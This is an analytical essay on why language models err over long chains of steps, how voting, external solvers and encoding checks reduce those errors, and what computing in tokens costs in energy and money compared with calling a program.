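Models that reason in text before answering stay accurate over much longer chains of simple steps. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (May 2026) studies the equivalence class problem, in which a model has to follow chains of stated equivalences. At size 144, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking erred on about 1% of problems, while Gemini-3-Flash, tested without such reasoning, erred on about 22%. The error rate of an earlier reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed below 1% but grew with chain length as the compounding formula predicts. If a 1% error rate came from 144 independent steps, each step would fail about once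 in 14,000 times, and a chain of 10,000 such steps would succeed about half the time.

Splitting a long problem into separate model calls is another way to reduce errors. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, while a loop that repeatedly calls transformers and stores its state in external memory can. Their September 2026 experiment compared the two approaches on 1,300 expressions with 1 to 30 arithmetic operators. The single model received the whole expression and could write out its reasoning in one response. The agent used the same model to work through the expression one operator at a time.

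The agent's tools did not choose operators, calculate or check anything. For 15/5 + 19/3, the model chose the first division, a tool fetched "15/5" from memory, the model answered 3, and another tool replaced the division with 3. The experiment therefore shows how much smaller steps and an external memory help, but it does not measure the value of an external solver.

At 30 operators, the agent beat the single model by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes did no better than the single model, or worse, because every extra call can introduce an error. Over all lengths, the agent raised GLM4.5-air's accuracy from 73% to 83%. It still failed on 216 expressions: 66 because of wrong arithmetic, 60 because it chose operators in the wrong order, and 90 because the answer ran too long or had the wrong format. A perfect calculator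 could have prevented only the 66 arithmetic failures, raising accuracy to about 88% at most. These are small or older models, and current ones would have higher absolute scores.

### Voting at every step

The best counterargument to the compounding formula is redundancy. Suppose three copies of a model answer the same question, each independently wrong 1% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority errs only if at least two copies do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With eleven copies, it falls below one in a billion. Engineers have long used redundancy in computer memory and communications, where stray bit flips are common and error-correcting codes repair them.

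*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. In the 2025 experiments that made the puzzle a test for language models, models working alone usually solved it with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

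Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and in between make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The call returned the next move and the resulting position. Calls went on until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single call errs with probability e, and all wrong calls agree on the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

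1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))ᵏ).

Suppose the model's error rate is 1 in 1,000, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues found for its shorter responses. A lead of two votes then gives the wrong move about once in a million steps, and the model would solve the whole puzzle about 35% of the time. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one step in a billion and raises the success rate to 99.9%, with only about one more call per step. The researchers used a lead of three and completed the run without a wrong move.

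The vote has to come after every step. If each call handled many steps, the chance of two calls agreeing on all of them would fall rapidly, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of steps per call. With one step per call, the cost grows only slightly faster than the total number of steps.

The result shows that a language model's error rate need not derail every very long task. But the case was favourable, because the steps were tiny and nearly identical, the prompt supplied the strategy, and a conventional program counted the votes and passed the position along. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle and say they chose it to test execution rather than insight. In a smaller experiment, they let the model break problems down itself. With voting, it solved all the five-digit multiplications they tried and about 95% of the six-digit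 ones.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

The compounding formula requires that a mistake at one step not make a mistake at the next step more likely. Voting requires a different kind of independence, in which copies working on the same step do not tend to go wrong together. Bie and colleagues' evidence about random carries supports only independence between steps.

Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps, and on a tenth of those every copy gives the same wrong answer. Voting then cannot push the error per step below 0.1%, however many votes are taken, and a task of 1,000 steps fails more often than not. If the model gives the right answer to a step only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. It wins 23% of the time when an answer needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a lead of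 ten. Sato's 127 × 82 is the extreme case. He made the model choose its most probable token every time, so a thousand copies with the same prompt would all give the same wrong answer, 10,314.

Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared mistakes by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 steps. No step went wrong both times. By the 3/N bound, that result is compatible with shared mistakes on up to three steps in 10,000, or about 300 in the full puzzle. The full run did produce some. If mistakes had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps, but there were many more such steps when the researchers counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed a good part of the excess, because long or badly formatted answers often come from faulty reasoning.

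Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from the bottom up, and in the published examples of wrong answers, the model mistook the first disk on one list, disk 14, for the top disk, which was disk 2. Two wrong answers gave the same move, disk 13 onto that peg, and differed only in where they listed it in the new position. The system counted votes for the move and position together, so these wrong votes were split. If it had counted votes for moves alone, they would have been added together against the right answer.

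Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or mixing different models, so that copies share fewer mistakes. Either may help, but neither shows that the remaining mistakes are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli raised the same problem for separately written versions of a program that vote on the result. They found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to take it as an axiom. Measuring a joint failure rate of one in a billion for two versions would again take three billion tests. The Miller–Rabin test avoids this problem because its program draws fresh random numbers for each round and a theorem bounds the error for any candidate. No such theorem covers a language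 model sampled several times on one prompt.

For a puzzle like this, checking moves with ordinary code is also simpler than adding more votes. Disk 13 cannot go on top of disk 2, and a few lines of code enforcing that rule would have immediately rejected both wrong answers at step 10,241.

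## Errors in handing a problem to a solver

A few lines of code can reject an illegal move in the Towers of Hanoi because the rules are short and undisputed. Most problems, however, arrive in ordinary language, and a model has to encode them before a solver can start. The solver then returns the correct answer to the encoded problem, even if that differs from the problem the user had in mind. This is the main objection to the claim that separate solvers err less, because a system can often give wrong answers even if its solver's own error rate is close to zero.

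### Four steps in a row

A system with an external solver answers correctly if four steps go well. The model decides to call the solver, it writes a faithful encoding, the solver runs and returns a correct result, and the model reports that result accurately. Let c, e, s and r be the chances that these steps succeed, each measured on the cases in which the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that all four succeed is

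c × e × s × r.

Suppose the chances are 0.99, 0.95, 1 and 0.995. Their product is 0.936, so the system is right about 94% of the time. The solver never fails here, so a better one would not improve accuracy. Halving the encoding errors, which raises e from 0.95 to 0.975, would increase accuracy to about 96%.

Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others:

| Step | Chance in the example | Typical failure | How it comes to light |
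|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | 0.99 | The model does the sum itself and gets it wrong | The log shows no call |
| Writing the encoding | 0.95 | The model reverses or omits a constraint | Often it does not |
| Running the solver | 1 | The search runs out of time | The solver reports it |
| Reporting the result | 0.995 | The model copies a number wrongly | The reply differs from the solver's output |

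Sato does not report how often models fail to call a tool, but his examples suggest where such failures would do harm. A model may work out a small multiplication instead of calling a calculator, and GPT-5.2's short horizons show that even small problems are not always safe to solve without a tool. For the last step, he cites a finding that models become sharply less certain right after a tool returns a result. He notes that tool output tends to differ from the text that models were trained on.

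Ordinary code, rather than the model, can send every problem of a certain kind to the solver and copy the result into the reply. It cannot write the encoding, because that requires understanding what the user wrote.

Together, these errors can cause many failures. Even with tools, the models that Guo and colleagues tested failed on 6–24% of the puzzles, which a standard search program can solve.

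### A correct answer to the wrong problem

Here is a short word problem. A bakery can fill up to 30 trays a day with rolls or loaves. A tray of rolls earns €4 and a tray of loaves earns €6. It must make at least twice as many trays of rolls as trays of loaves. How much can it earn?

Let R be the number of trays of rolls and L the number of trays of loaves. A correct encoding maximises 4R + 6L subject to R + L ≤ 30 and R ≥ 2L. The solver returns 20 trays of rolls and 10 of loaves, which earn €140.

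A model could easily write 2R ≥ L instead. "Twice" and "rolls" are close together in the sentence, and the formula looks plausible. The solver then returns 10 trays of rolls and 20 of loaves, which earn €160, and marks this plan optimal. The plan is optimal for that encoding, and a certificate proving it would pass any checker. The wrong plan also earns more, so it looks better to the baker.

Some of these errors would happen without a solver, because a network that did the whole computation internally would still have to understand the sentence and could also reverse the condition. Only errors in writing the formal encoding, deciding whether to call the solver and reporting its result are specific to the handover.

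To compare the two approaches fairly, suppose that a model misunderstands 2% of problems whether or not it uses a solver, and that the other encoding errors are slips in translation. A network working alone then succeeds with probability 0.98 × a, where a is its chance of computing correctly. The system with a perfect solver succeeds with probability 0.936, so the network would do better alone if a were above about 0.955.

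The system risks a handover error once per problem, whereas the network risks a computing error at every step, so the better choice depends on the length of the computation. At one error in 10,000 independent steps, the network's chance of a correct answer drops below 95.5% after about 460 steps, and using the solver is more reliable only on problems longer than that. A larger problem need not be harder to encode, since a bakery with 3,000 trays needs the same constraints as a smaller one, but a problem with many more kinds of rule usually is harder.

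Published results for models solving constraint problems alone are far below 95.5%. *ConstraintBench* (February 2026) tested six frontier models on 200 planning tasks without a solver. The best model met all the constraints on 65.0% of tasks, and no model found a solution that was both valid and optimal on more than 30.5%. Results depended heavily on the type of task. On average, the models met the constraints on 85.0% of tasks about where to place facilities but on only 0.8% of those about assigning crews. Newer models may do better, but they would have to improve a great deal before the handover became the larger source of error.

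### How often the encoding is wrong

Systems in which a language model translates logic problems for a solver became common in 2023. Early examples are Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) lists systems from that year that translated text into SAT formulas, first-order logic, logic programs and a planning language. Many of the early failures were easy to detect. Chen cites a 2023 finding that syntax errors and endless loops made up 52.9% of the mistakes that OpenAI's Codex made when it translated a set of yes-or-no questions.

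Later tests used harder problems. CP-Bench (Michailidis et al., 2025) contains 101 constraint problems described in words, such as timetables, packing problems and puzzles. The best fixed workflow in that study, in which GPT-4-turbo wrote several encodings and then checked its own work, solved about 70%. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) replaced the fixed sequence with an agent that writes Python code, runs it and revises the encoding based on the solver's output until it accepts the result. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 problems in each of three runs.

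One of the puzzles shows how feedback helps. The task was to assign digits to letters so that a sum of 20-digit numbers is correct. The agent first treated each number as a single variable, which was too large for the solver and caused an error. It then solved the puzzle by rewriting the encoding to add column by column with carries.

The agent also used a much newer model, and Szeider had changed the benchmark, so the two scores do not measure the value of feedback alone. He clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements, specified the output format for every problem and repaired 19 of the reference models, the encodings used to judge whether an answer is correct. He says that a direct comparison is not possible because the fixed workflow could benefit from the clarifications too. In his 2026 tutorial slides, he is less careful and credits feedback from execution with closing the gap.

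The repairs matter beyond this one comparison. One problem statement asked for the shortest tour between points without saying whether to round distances or cut off their decimals, so a distance of 2.83 could count as 3 or 2. This choice can change which tour is best, so a model that picked the other option would have received a zero without making a mistake. Ten of the reference models also contained symmetry-breaking constraints, which speed up a search by keeping only one of several equivalent solutions. These constraints caused other correct answers to be rejected.

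The other nine had errors of logic, although they came from collections that specialists maintain, so people make encoding mistakes too. The original 70% must therefore have reflected the benchmark's mistakes as well as the models'. The 100% shows only what a strong model can do once someone has made the statement clear. Users rarely get that help, and the hardest statements to make precise, such as what counts as harm, are far vaguer than a rule about rounding. Even if the 101 problems were a random sample of those people bring to solvers, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of 3%.

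### Right answers from wrong encodings

These tests may also miss mistakes, because they check the solution and not the encoding. Suppose a tray of rolls in the bakery problem earned €6 and a tray of loaves €4. Both encodings would then give 30 trays of rolls and €180, so the tests would miss the reversed constraint.

DCP-Bench-Open, the successor to CP-Bench, tests whether a model's encoding still works when the data change. Its January 2026 version has 164 problems, and for 23 of them it runs the same encoding on further sets of data that the model has not seen. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 each solved 18 of the 23 with the data in the prompt, but only 14 (61%) with every set. The models had often written details of the prompt's data, such as the size of a list, into the encoding.

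On the same benchmark, a fixed workflow recently solved 91% of the full set of problems using only the data in the prompt. GPT-5.1 wrote ten encodings of each problem, a vote over their solutions selected one, and the model then had up to ten rounds to correct it. Two of the 15 failures were visible, a crash and a result in the wrong format. In the other 13, the program ran but gave a wrong solution or none.

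The choice of formal language also made a large difference. On its first attempt, GPT-5.1 solved 70% of the problems with CPMpy, a Python library for constraints, and 38% with MiniZinc, even though both describe problems at a similar level of abstraction. Michailidis and colleagues partly attribute this to the amount of Python in the training data. Many of the test problems come from textbooks, so a company's scheduling problem, with more data and more rules, may be harder.

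Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, report similar figures from May 2026 for MiniZinc. Their system solved 67% to 86% of 100 problems, depending on the model, with the best result from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. None of these tests included the strongest models of autumn 2026, which probably do better, but for now the 0.95 in the example is higher than the published results on unseen data.

### Catching mistakes before they matter

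The simplest defence is to check the form of an encoding. Szeider's MCP Solver, a program that connects language models to several solvers, lets the model add, replace or delete one constraint at a time. After each edit it checks the grammar and types, and it rejects invalid edits with a message that gives the line and column. Chen's system went further and, as the model wrote, blocked every token that would break the grammar. After an equals sign, for example, the model might be able to write only "True" or "False".

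The restriction removed most crashes but few of the other mistakes. In Chen's experiment with small models, the share of questions that ended without an answer fell from 17.8% to 1.5% with the restriction. Accuracy rose only six points, from 48.5% to 54.5%, and the same model reasoning in plain prose got 60.6%.

Repairing crashes can make errors harder to see. When Michailidis and colleagues let Kimi K2 review its own encodings once, visible errors fell from 37 to 16, but the number of encodings that ran and gave a wrong solution or none rose from 17 to 31. The model failed on fewer problems overall, but a larger share of its failures produced no visible error. With GPT-5.1, a review reduced both kinds of error.

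#### Comparing several encodings

If several encodings written separately give the same answer, a shared mistake is less likely. In Song and Cohen's tests with the model Qwen3-Next, three agents each wrote an encoding and a vote over their solutions chose one. The vote picked a correct encoding for 78.0% of the problems. At least one of the three was correct for 86.3%, so a better way of choosing among them could have gained at most about eight points.

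Song and Cohen also had agents write checkers, short programs that test a solution against the problem's description. These agents did not see the encodings, so that they would not copy mistakes from them. The checkers were often wrong. When the system revised encodings strictly to pass them, accuracy did not improve, and the share of problems with at least one correct encoding fell to 83.7%. The full system, which lets an agent reject a failed check and has three further agents weigh all the evidence before they vote, reached 82.3% accuracy.

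Their system treats "unsatisfiable" as a failure and asks the model to repair the encoding. If no roster can satisfy a hospital's constraints, this rule would push the model to change a correct encoding until the solver returned a roster. The benchmark does not test for this weakness because every problem in it has a solution, so the rule is sensible there.

Besides counting votes, a solver can search for a case that one encoding allows and another forbids, provided the two use the same variables. For the bakery, it might find 10 trays of rolls and 20 of loaves. The system could then ask the baker whether that plan is acceptable, which the baker can answer without reading any formulas. The method is harder to apply in general because, as Michailidis and colleagues point out, two correct encodings of a complex problem may use quite different variables. It also can't detect a misreading that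 every encoding shares, and a shared misreading is likely if the problem statement is ambiguous.

#### Translating back into words

Another defence is to have a model describe the encoding in plain language so that the user can check it against the original request. The model would describe the reversed constraint as "twice the number of roll trays must be at least the number of loaf trays", and a careful reader could spot the error.

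Translating the encoding back into words works best if the model that writes the description has not seen the original request. Otherwise it may describe the intended encoding instead of the actual one. The self-review in DCP-Bench-Open lacks this safeguard, since the same model explains its code with the problem statement in its context. The check also depends on someone being willing to read the whole description. The median problem in that benchmark has 12 constraints in its reference model, which a person can read through, but the largest has 2,463. A description can also repeat an ambiguity in the request, so the user may approve it even though the encoding uses a different meaning from the one they intended.

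#### Contracts on tool calls

A contract states what must be true before a program runs (the precondition) and what must be true of its result (the postcondition). *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to every tool that a model can call. The system keeps a table of established facts, blocks a call if the table does not meet the tool's precondition, and discards a result that does not meet the postcondition. These checks protect the steps before and after the solver runs.

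In tests on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real online tools, the contracts rejected 29.4% of all calls. The preconditions stopped 17.6%, most often because the model had made up a value, such as a file identifier. The postconditions rejected 11.8%, more than half of them because the tool had reported success but returned nothing. GPT-5.2's average success rate across three groups of tasks was 57.0% with the contracts and 37.6% without them. Some caution is warranted because the paper's conclusion describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate models, which does not match the system in the rest of the paper.

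The published examples also show how shallow such contracts can be. A user asks about the weather in New York, and a tool returns a temperature of 72 and "sunny". The system rejects this result because the contract also requires humidity, then accepts another tool's result that includes it. The rule checks only that fields exist and have the right types, so a wrong temperature could still pass.

The same kind of contract on the bakery's solver would require an encoding that compiles and a result with two whole numbers marked as optimal. An encoding with the reversed constraint would meet both conditions. A stricter contract could check that the plan has at least twice as many trays of rolls as loaves, but someone would have to write that rule correctly from the same sentence. The check would still help if a different person or model wrote it, because a wrong plan would pass only if both made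 compatible mistakes.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon combines several of these defences in Automated Reasoning checks, a service that became generally available in August 2025 as part of Bedrock, its cloud platform for running AI models. A company uploads a document such as its parental leave policy, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules. Staff can read, edit and test the rules. When a chatbot later answers an employee's question, the service translates the question and the answer into the same variables. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on missing facts.

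This arrangement gives people time to examine part of the encoding in advance, so they can correct a reversed rule once, before it affects thousands of answers. The service still has to translate every new question and answer. If the policy requires twelve months of service and an employee writes "I started last spring", a model must work out how many months that is. Several models translate the text, and the customer can set how closely they must agree before the service accepts the result. A stricter setting should let fewer wrong translations through, but it leaves more answers unchecked.

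Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", but that is a best case, and customers cannot infer from it how the service will perform on their own documents. Even at 99%, a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day would receive about 100 wrong verdicts. A more accurate solver would hardly reduce that number if the mistakes come mainly from translation, as they did in the published tests.

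## The energy and money cost of computing in tokens

Calling a solver uses tokens, because the model has to write the encoding and read the result. Even if the solver uses less money and energy per exact operation, calling it saves money and energy overall only when the computation is long enough to offset those tokens.

### Energy per token and per instruction

To produce one token, a model uses nearly all of its weights. Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, carries out at least 64 billion multiplications and additions per token. In the usual 16-bit format the weights fill 64 gigabytes, and the graphics processor (GPU) must read them all from memory on each pass. Moving that much data takes a lot of energy, so operators process requests in batches, and each pass produces one token for every request in the batch. Each request still needs its own stored keys and values for its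 earlier tokens, which take up more memory as the text grows.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the GPU energy of 46 models. In ordinary conversation, Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules (J) per token in batches of 512. When it reasoned through hard problems in text, the longer responses limited the batch to 128 and the energy rose to 0.312 J per token. An average reasoned response had 7,035 tokens and used 2,192 J, 23 times the energy of a conversational reply. A model of similar size that activates only a small part of its weights for each token used 3.56 times less energy per token.

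These GPU measurements leave out the energy used by the rest of the computer and the building. According to Chung and colleagues, AI chips draw 50–70% of a data centre's power. In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) measured a whole server with two GPUs and two large ordinary processors, and found that the ordinary processors used 59–65% of the energy. The total energy per token may therefore be about 1.4 to 3 times the GPU figure.

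Estimates from Microsoft include these overheads. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, modelled systems with more than 200 billion weights under the conditions of a busy commercial service. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, gives their 2026 results as 0.31 watt-hours for a query with 300 output tokens and 3.91 for one with 5,000. The abstract on Microsoft's website has slightly higher values, 0.34 and 4.32. A watt-hour is 3,600 J, so the figures compare as follows:

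| Workload | Output tokens | Energy per response | Energy per token | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, conversation | 627 | 95 J | 0.15 J | GPU only |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 7,035 | 2,192 J | 0.31 J | GPU only |
| Very large models, short query | 300 | 1,116 J | 3.7 J | Data centre |
| Very large models, long query | 5,000 | 14,076 J | 2.8 J | Data centre |

A processor core does much less work per instruction. It fetches the instruction, reads one or two numbers, combines them and stores the result. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Estimating energy use for Apple silicon chips* (2023), one program kept a fast core of an Apple chip busy at 3,228 MHz for 1.3 seconds and used about 1.28 J. That is about 0.3 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) for each of 4.2 billion clock cycles. Such a core usually completes at least one instruction per cycle, so an instruction uses about 0.3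 nanojoules or less.

Other measurements suggest similar values. Hackaday's results for recent laptops and a small desktop work out at 0.13–0.19 nanojoules per floating-point operation, although one instruction can perform several of these. Energy use also depends on the processor. In *A Comparative Analysis of ARM and x86-64 Laptop-Class Processors* (Özyılmaz, 2026), an Apple M3 used about a sixth as much energy as a 2019 AMD laptop processor to run the same two small programs. One nanojoule per instruction is a cautious round figure that allows for less efficient machines.

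At that rate, one Qwen token at 0.312 J uses as much energy as 312 million instructions. It uses this much because the network does 64 billion operations for every token, even when the token is a single digit. Each operation takes only about five trillionths of a joule, roughly a thirtieth of what the laptops needed, partly because the GPU works with shorter numbers.

### One multiplication, three ways

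Suppose a user asks Qwen 3 32B for 47 × 36, and every generated token costs 0.312 J.

The model can answer directly. Its tokeniser gives each digit its own token, so `1692` and the marker that ends the reply take five tokens.

A model can also reason before it answers, writing out partial products and then checking them by another method. This might use 2,000 tokens, still far below the model's average on hard problems.

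Finally, the model can call an interpreter. The command `python -c "print(47*36)"` takes about a dozen tokens, and the tool's name and the markers around the call take perhaps 18 more. When the result comes back, it writes its five-token answer.

| Method | Tokens generated | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5 | 1.6 J |
| Reasoning in text | 2,000 | 624 J |
| Interpreter | 35 | 10.9 J |

The interpreter itself uses almost no energy. Python needs about 20 milliseconds of processor time to start, or 0.02 J on a core that draws one watt, and the multiplication takes less than a millionth of a joule. The model also uses energy to read the tool's description in the prompt and the result, but a GPU reads many tokens at once, so it uses less energy per token reading than writing.

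For 47 × 36, a direct answer costs about a seventh as much as an interpreter call. It is a good choice only if it is right, and Sato's horizons show that direct answers start to fail on products not much larger than this one. If a model reasons at length before every answer, the interpreter is cheaper even for this problem, by a factor of 57.

### The break-even length

Let a computation have n elementary steps. If the model does it in text, it writes k tokens per step, and each token costs t. If it makes a call, it writes h extra tokens, and a program then spends q instructions on each step at a cost of i per instruction. The answer itself costs the same either way. Text costs n × k × t, and the call costs h × t + n × q × i. They are equal when

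n = h × t / (k × t − q × i).

This estimate assumes that a call adds 30 tokens and that each step takes 10 tokens in text or 100 instructions in Python, which is slow for a programming language. Each step then uses 3.12 J in text and a ten-millionth of a joule in the program. The program's energy per step is small enough to ignore, so the formula reduces to n = h / k = 30 / 10 = 3 steps. A call uses less energy for any longer computation.

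The energy per token cancels out of the formula because the call and the written steps both consist of tokens. Using less energy per token therefore reduces the energy used by both without changing the break-even length. Oviedo and colleagues think that better models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy per query by 8–20 times. After a twentyfold cut, a step in text would still use over a million times as much energy as a step in the program.

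Longer encodings raise the break-even point. Szeider's CP-Agent read about 37,000 tokens and wrote about 3,000 per constraint problem. If reading a token cost a quarter as much as writing one, that would equal about 12,000 written tokens, and the break-even point would be about 1,200 steps. A program runs that many steps in well under a millisecond, and searches for an optimal timetable usually need far more.

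The cheaper choice can be the less reliable one. In the bakery comparison, a call was more reliable than the network alone only for computations longer than about 460 steps. Under the same assumptions, a 100-step computation would be cheaper with a call but more likely to be correct without one.

The formula also leaves out waiting time. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), says GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark generates more than 1,200 tokens per second. If a call takes half a second to start a secure environment and return a result, the model could have written 600 tokens in that time, enough for 60 steps. Measured in time, then, faster models do raise the break-even length. While the request waits, the system must also either keep its stored keys and values in GPU memory or compute them again later.

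### The speed of a compiled interpreter

Percepta's compiled transformer avoids the wait because it runs the program in its own token stream. Spivack's *The Internalization of Computation* gives its speed as 33,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, more than 25 times the speed of Codex-Spark. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, so even at 30,000 tokens per second the network executes at least 6,000 instructions per second. The Apple core, at one instruction per cycle, would execute 3.2 billion per second, about half a million times as many.

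The Sudoku demonstration took under three minutes, so at 33,000 tokens per second the trace had at most 5.9 million tokens and the program at most that many instructions. A processor running the program directly would finish in about 10 milliseconds, even if each WebAssembly instruction needed five of the processor's own. At the reported speed, a million tokens take 30 seconds, and a million instructions of five tokens each take two and a half minutes, though Tzamos says the network runs programs "for millions of steps in seconds".

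The energy figures for Qwen don't apply to this network, which is far smaller. If it kept one core busy at about a watt, each token would use around 30 millionths of a joule, one ten-thousandth of what a Qwen token uses. Each instruction would still use up to half a million times as much energy as it does when the same core runs the program directly.

That slowdown hardly matters for short programs. If an outside call takes half a second, a network running 6,000 instructions per second can finish a program of fewer than 3,000 instructions sooner. A fast compiled interpreter could therefore be useful inside a larger model for many small exact computations, each too short to justify the wait.

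### What a fixed token budget rules out

For long computations, the number of tokens required can determine whether a method is possible. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) uses a token budget that covers the prompt, the model's own text, and the tool's input and output. In the paper, a strategy is feasible for a model if the model has some chance of generating text that carries it out within that budget.

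A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and a loop over a billion numbers takes hardly any more. Checking them in text takes tokens for every number. At 10 tokens per check, a model would reach the 16,384-token limit Lin and Xu set in their experiments after about 1,600 numbers.

Their theorem generalises this. For any budget, there is a problem size beyond which a model with tools can carry out strategies that the same model cannot carry out in text. A model with tools can always ignore them, so it can also carry out any strategy that it could in text. The theorem holds when the problem size depends on the budget, as it does in the proof, although the printed wording seems to imply that one size works for every budget.

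The result applies to particular strategies, so a different strategy might reach the same answer in less text. For example, the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to N in far less text than adding them one by one. The result also assumes that the data fit within the token budget. Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with one short library call. The equations contain a million coefficients, which would exceed most token budgets unless the program can read them from a file.

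A compiled transformer that writes out its trace is subject to the same limit. A network that repeats its layers without writing anything would not be limited by the token budget, but each repetition would still use energy.

Lin and Xu also prove a stronger separation using a random oracle, an idealised box that returns an unpredictable m-bit string for each input. A model that can query the box always gets the right string, whereas a model without access has to guess and succeeds with probability 1 in 2ᵐ. This result is less relevant to solvers, because no amount of computation would produce the box's string, while a SAT solver has no such hidden information.

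In their experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model, had up to 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard mathematics problems. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solved only by the version with a Python interpreter, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. The comparison favours the tool somewhat, because only the version with the interpreter had extra training by reinforcement learning.

### Paying for a program once

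The calculations so far assume paying for a new model call each time. A model can save much more by writing a program that solves a whole class of problems. *REACOMP* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on puzzles in which a solver has to find an ordered list of text replacements that explains some examples. If "pat" becomes "bad" and "tap" becomes "dab", one solution is to replace p with b and then t with d.

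The researchers gave coding agents (models that write and run code) about 100 records of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, working on such puzzles. The agents turned the useful methods into ordinary Python programs, which then solved new puzzles without any model. On 1,216 hard puzzles with up to 20 replacements, the results were:

| Method | Solved | Model tokens at test time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
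| gpt-oss-120b, up to 32 attempts each | 68.4% | 332 million | $57.83 |
| A coding agent on each puzzle | 24.9% | 1,047 million | about $224 |
| One generated solver | 74.7% | 0 | $0.85, once |
| Seven generated solvers together | 84.7% | 0 | $7.11, once |
| Seven solvers, then gpt-oss-120b on the rest | 85.8% | 72 million | $19.89 |

The model's attempts cost nearly five cents per puzzle, so the cheapest solver paid for itself after 18 puzzles and the set of seven after about 150. At the model's average price per puzzle, adding $5 for the records would raise the cheapest solver's break-even point to about 120 puzzles. These costs exclude the electricity for running the Python programs, which should be tiny by comparison.

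On 1,008 easier puzzles, gpt-oss-120b solved 93.8%, the seven generated solvers together solved 91.3%, and the cheapest solver alone solved 65.7%. The solvers search by rules of thumb, so they may miss a solution that exists. But a program can test each proposed list by running it on the examples, and the combined system uses the model only when that test fails.

Writing code doesn't always repay its cost. Emami and colleagues had 11 open models write programs for 1,000 programming problems and then revise them over five rounds to make them faster. They compared the results with highly rated human solutions and defined the break-even point as

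energy spent on generation / energy saved per run.

In 42 of 44 combinations of model and settings, the generated programs used more energy per run than the human-written ones, so no number of runs could make up for the energy spent generating them. The other two combinations broke even after about 3.4 million and 64 million runs. These figures are the energy used to generate all 1,000 programs divided by the average saving per run. If all the programs were in use, each would need about 3,400 or 64,000 runs.

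Naik and colleagues replaced an average of 273,000 generated tokens per puzzle with a program, whereas Emami and colleagues used models to try to improve programs that were already good. Even a successful revision of such a program saves only a fraction of a joule.

### Prices and small savings

Token prices have fallen quickly, which weakens the money argument for external solvers more than the energy argument. Naik and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 77.8% on a logic benchmark, at a cost of $207. The model gpt-oss-120b, released a few months later in 2025, reached 79.6% for $17, though it had up to 32 attempts, with feedback after each.

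In the text-replacement tests, gpt-oss-120b cost about 17 cents per million tokens. If a rented processor core costs five cents an hour, the price of one token pays for about 40 million instructions. But the saving on a single problem may be too small to matter, because 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost only about $0.00035. If a programmer charges $50 to install and connect a solver, the solver has to replace about 140,000 such responses to recover that cost. At GPT-5's price in the same logic benchmark, about $6.30 per million tokens, the number falls to about 4,000.

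Computing in tokens does cost more than using an external solver, but the difference matters little for occasional small calculations. It matters much more for services that answer millions of questions and for long computations, where each step adds to the cost of generating text.

### When the solver's search explodes

The break-even formula assumes that the program takes about as many steps as the model. Solvers that search can take far more. For many kinds of problem, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Suppose a search doubles in length with every added variable and takes one second at 30 variables. It would take 12 days at 50 variables and about 35,000 years at 70. On a core that draws one watt, the 12-day search would use about a million joules, as much as 480 of Qwen's reasoned responses.

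A network that ran the same search internally would face the same explosion at a higher cost per step. It can do better only by guessing well instead of searching, and *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a few cases of this. The paper compared 14 models with CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool, which runs a program with symbols in place of inputs and collects the conditions for reaching each part of the code. An SMT solver then looks for values that meet those conditions. If a line runs only when x is greater than 10 and divisible by 7, the solver might return 14.

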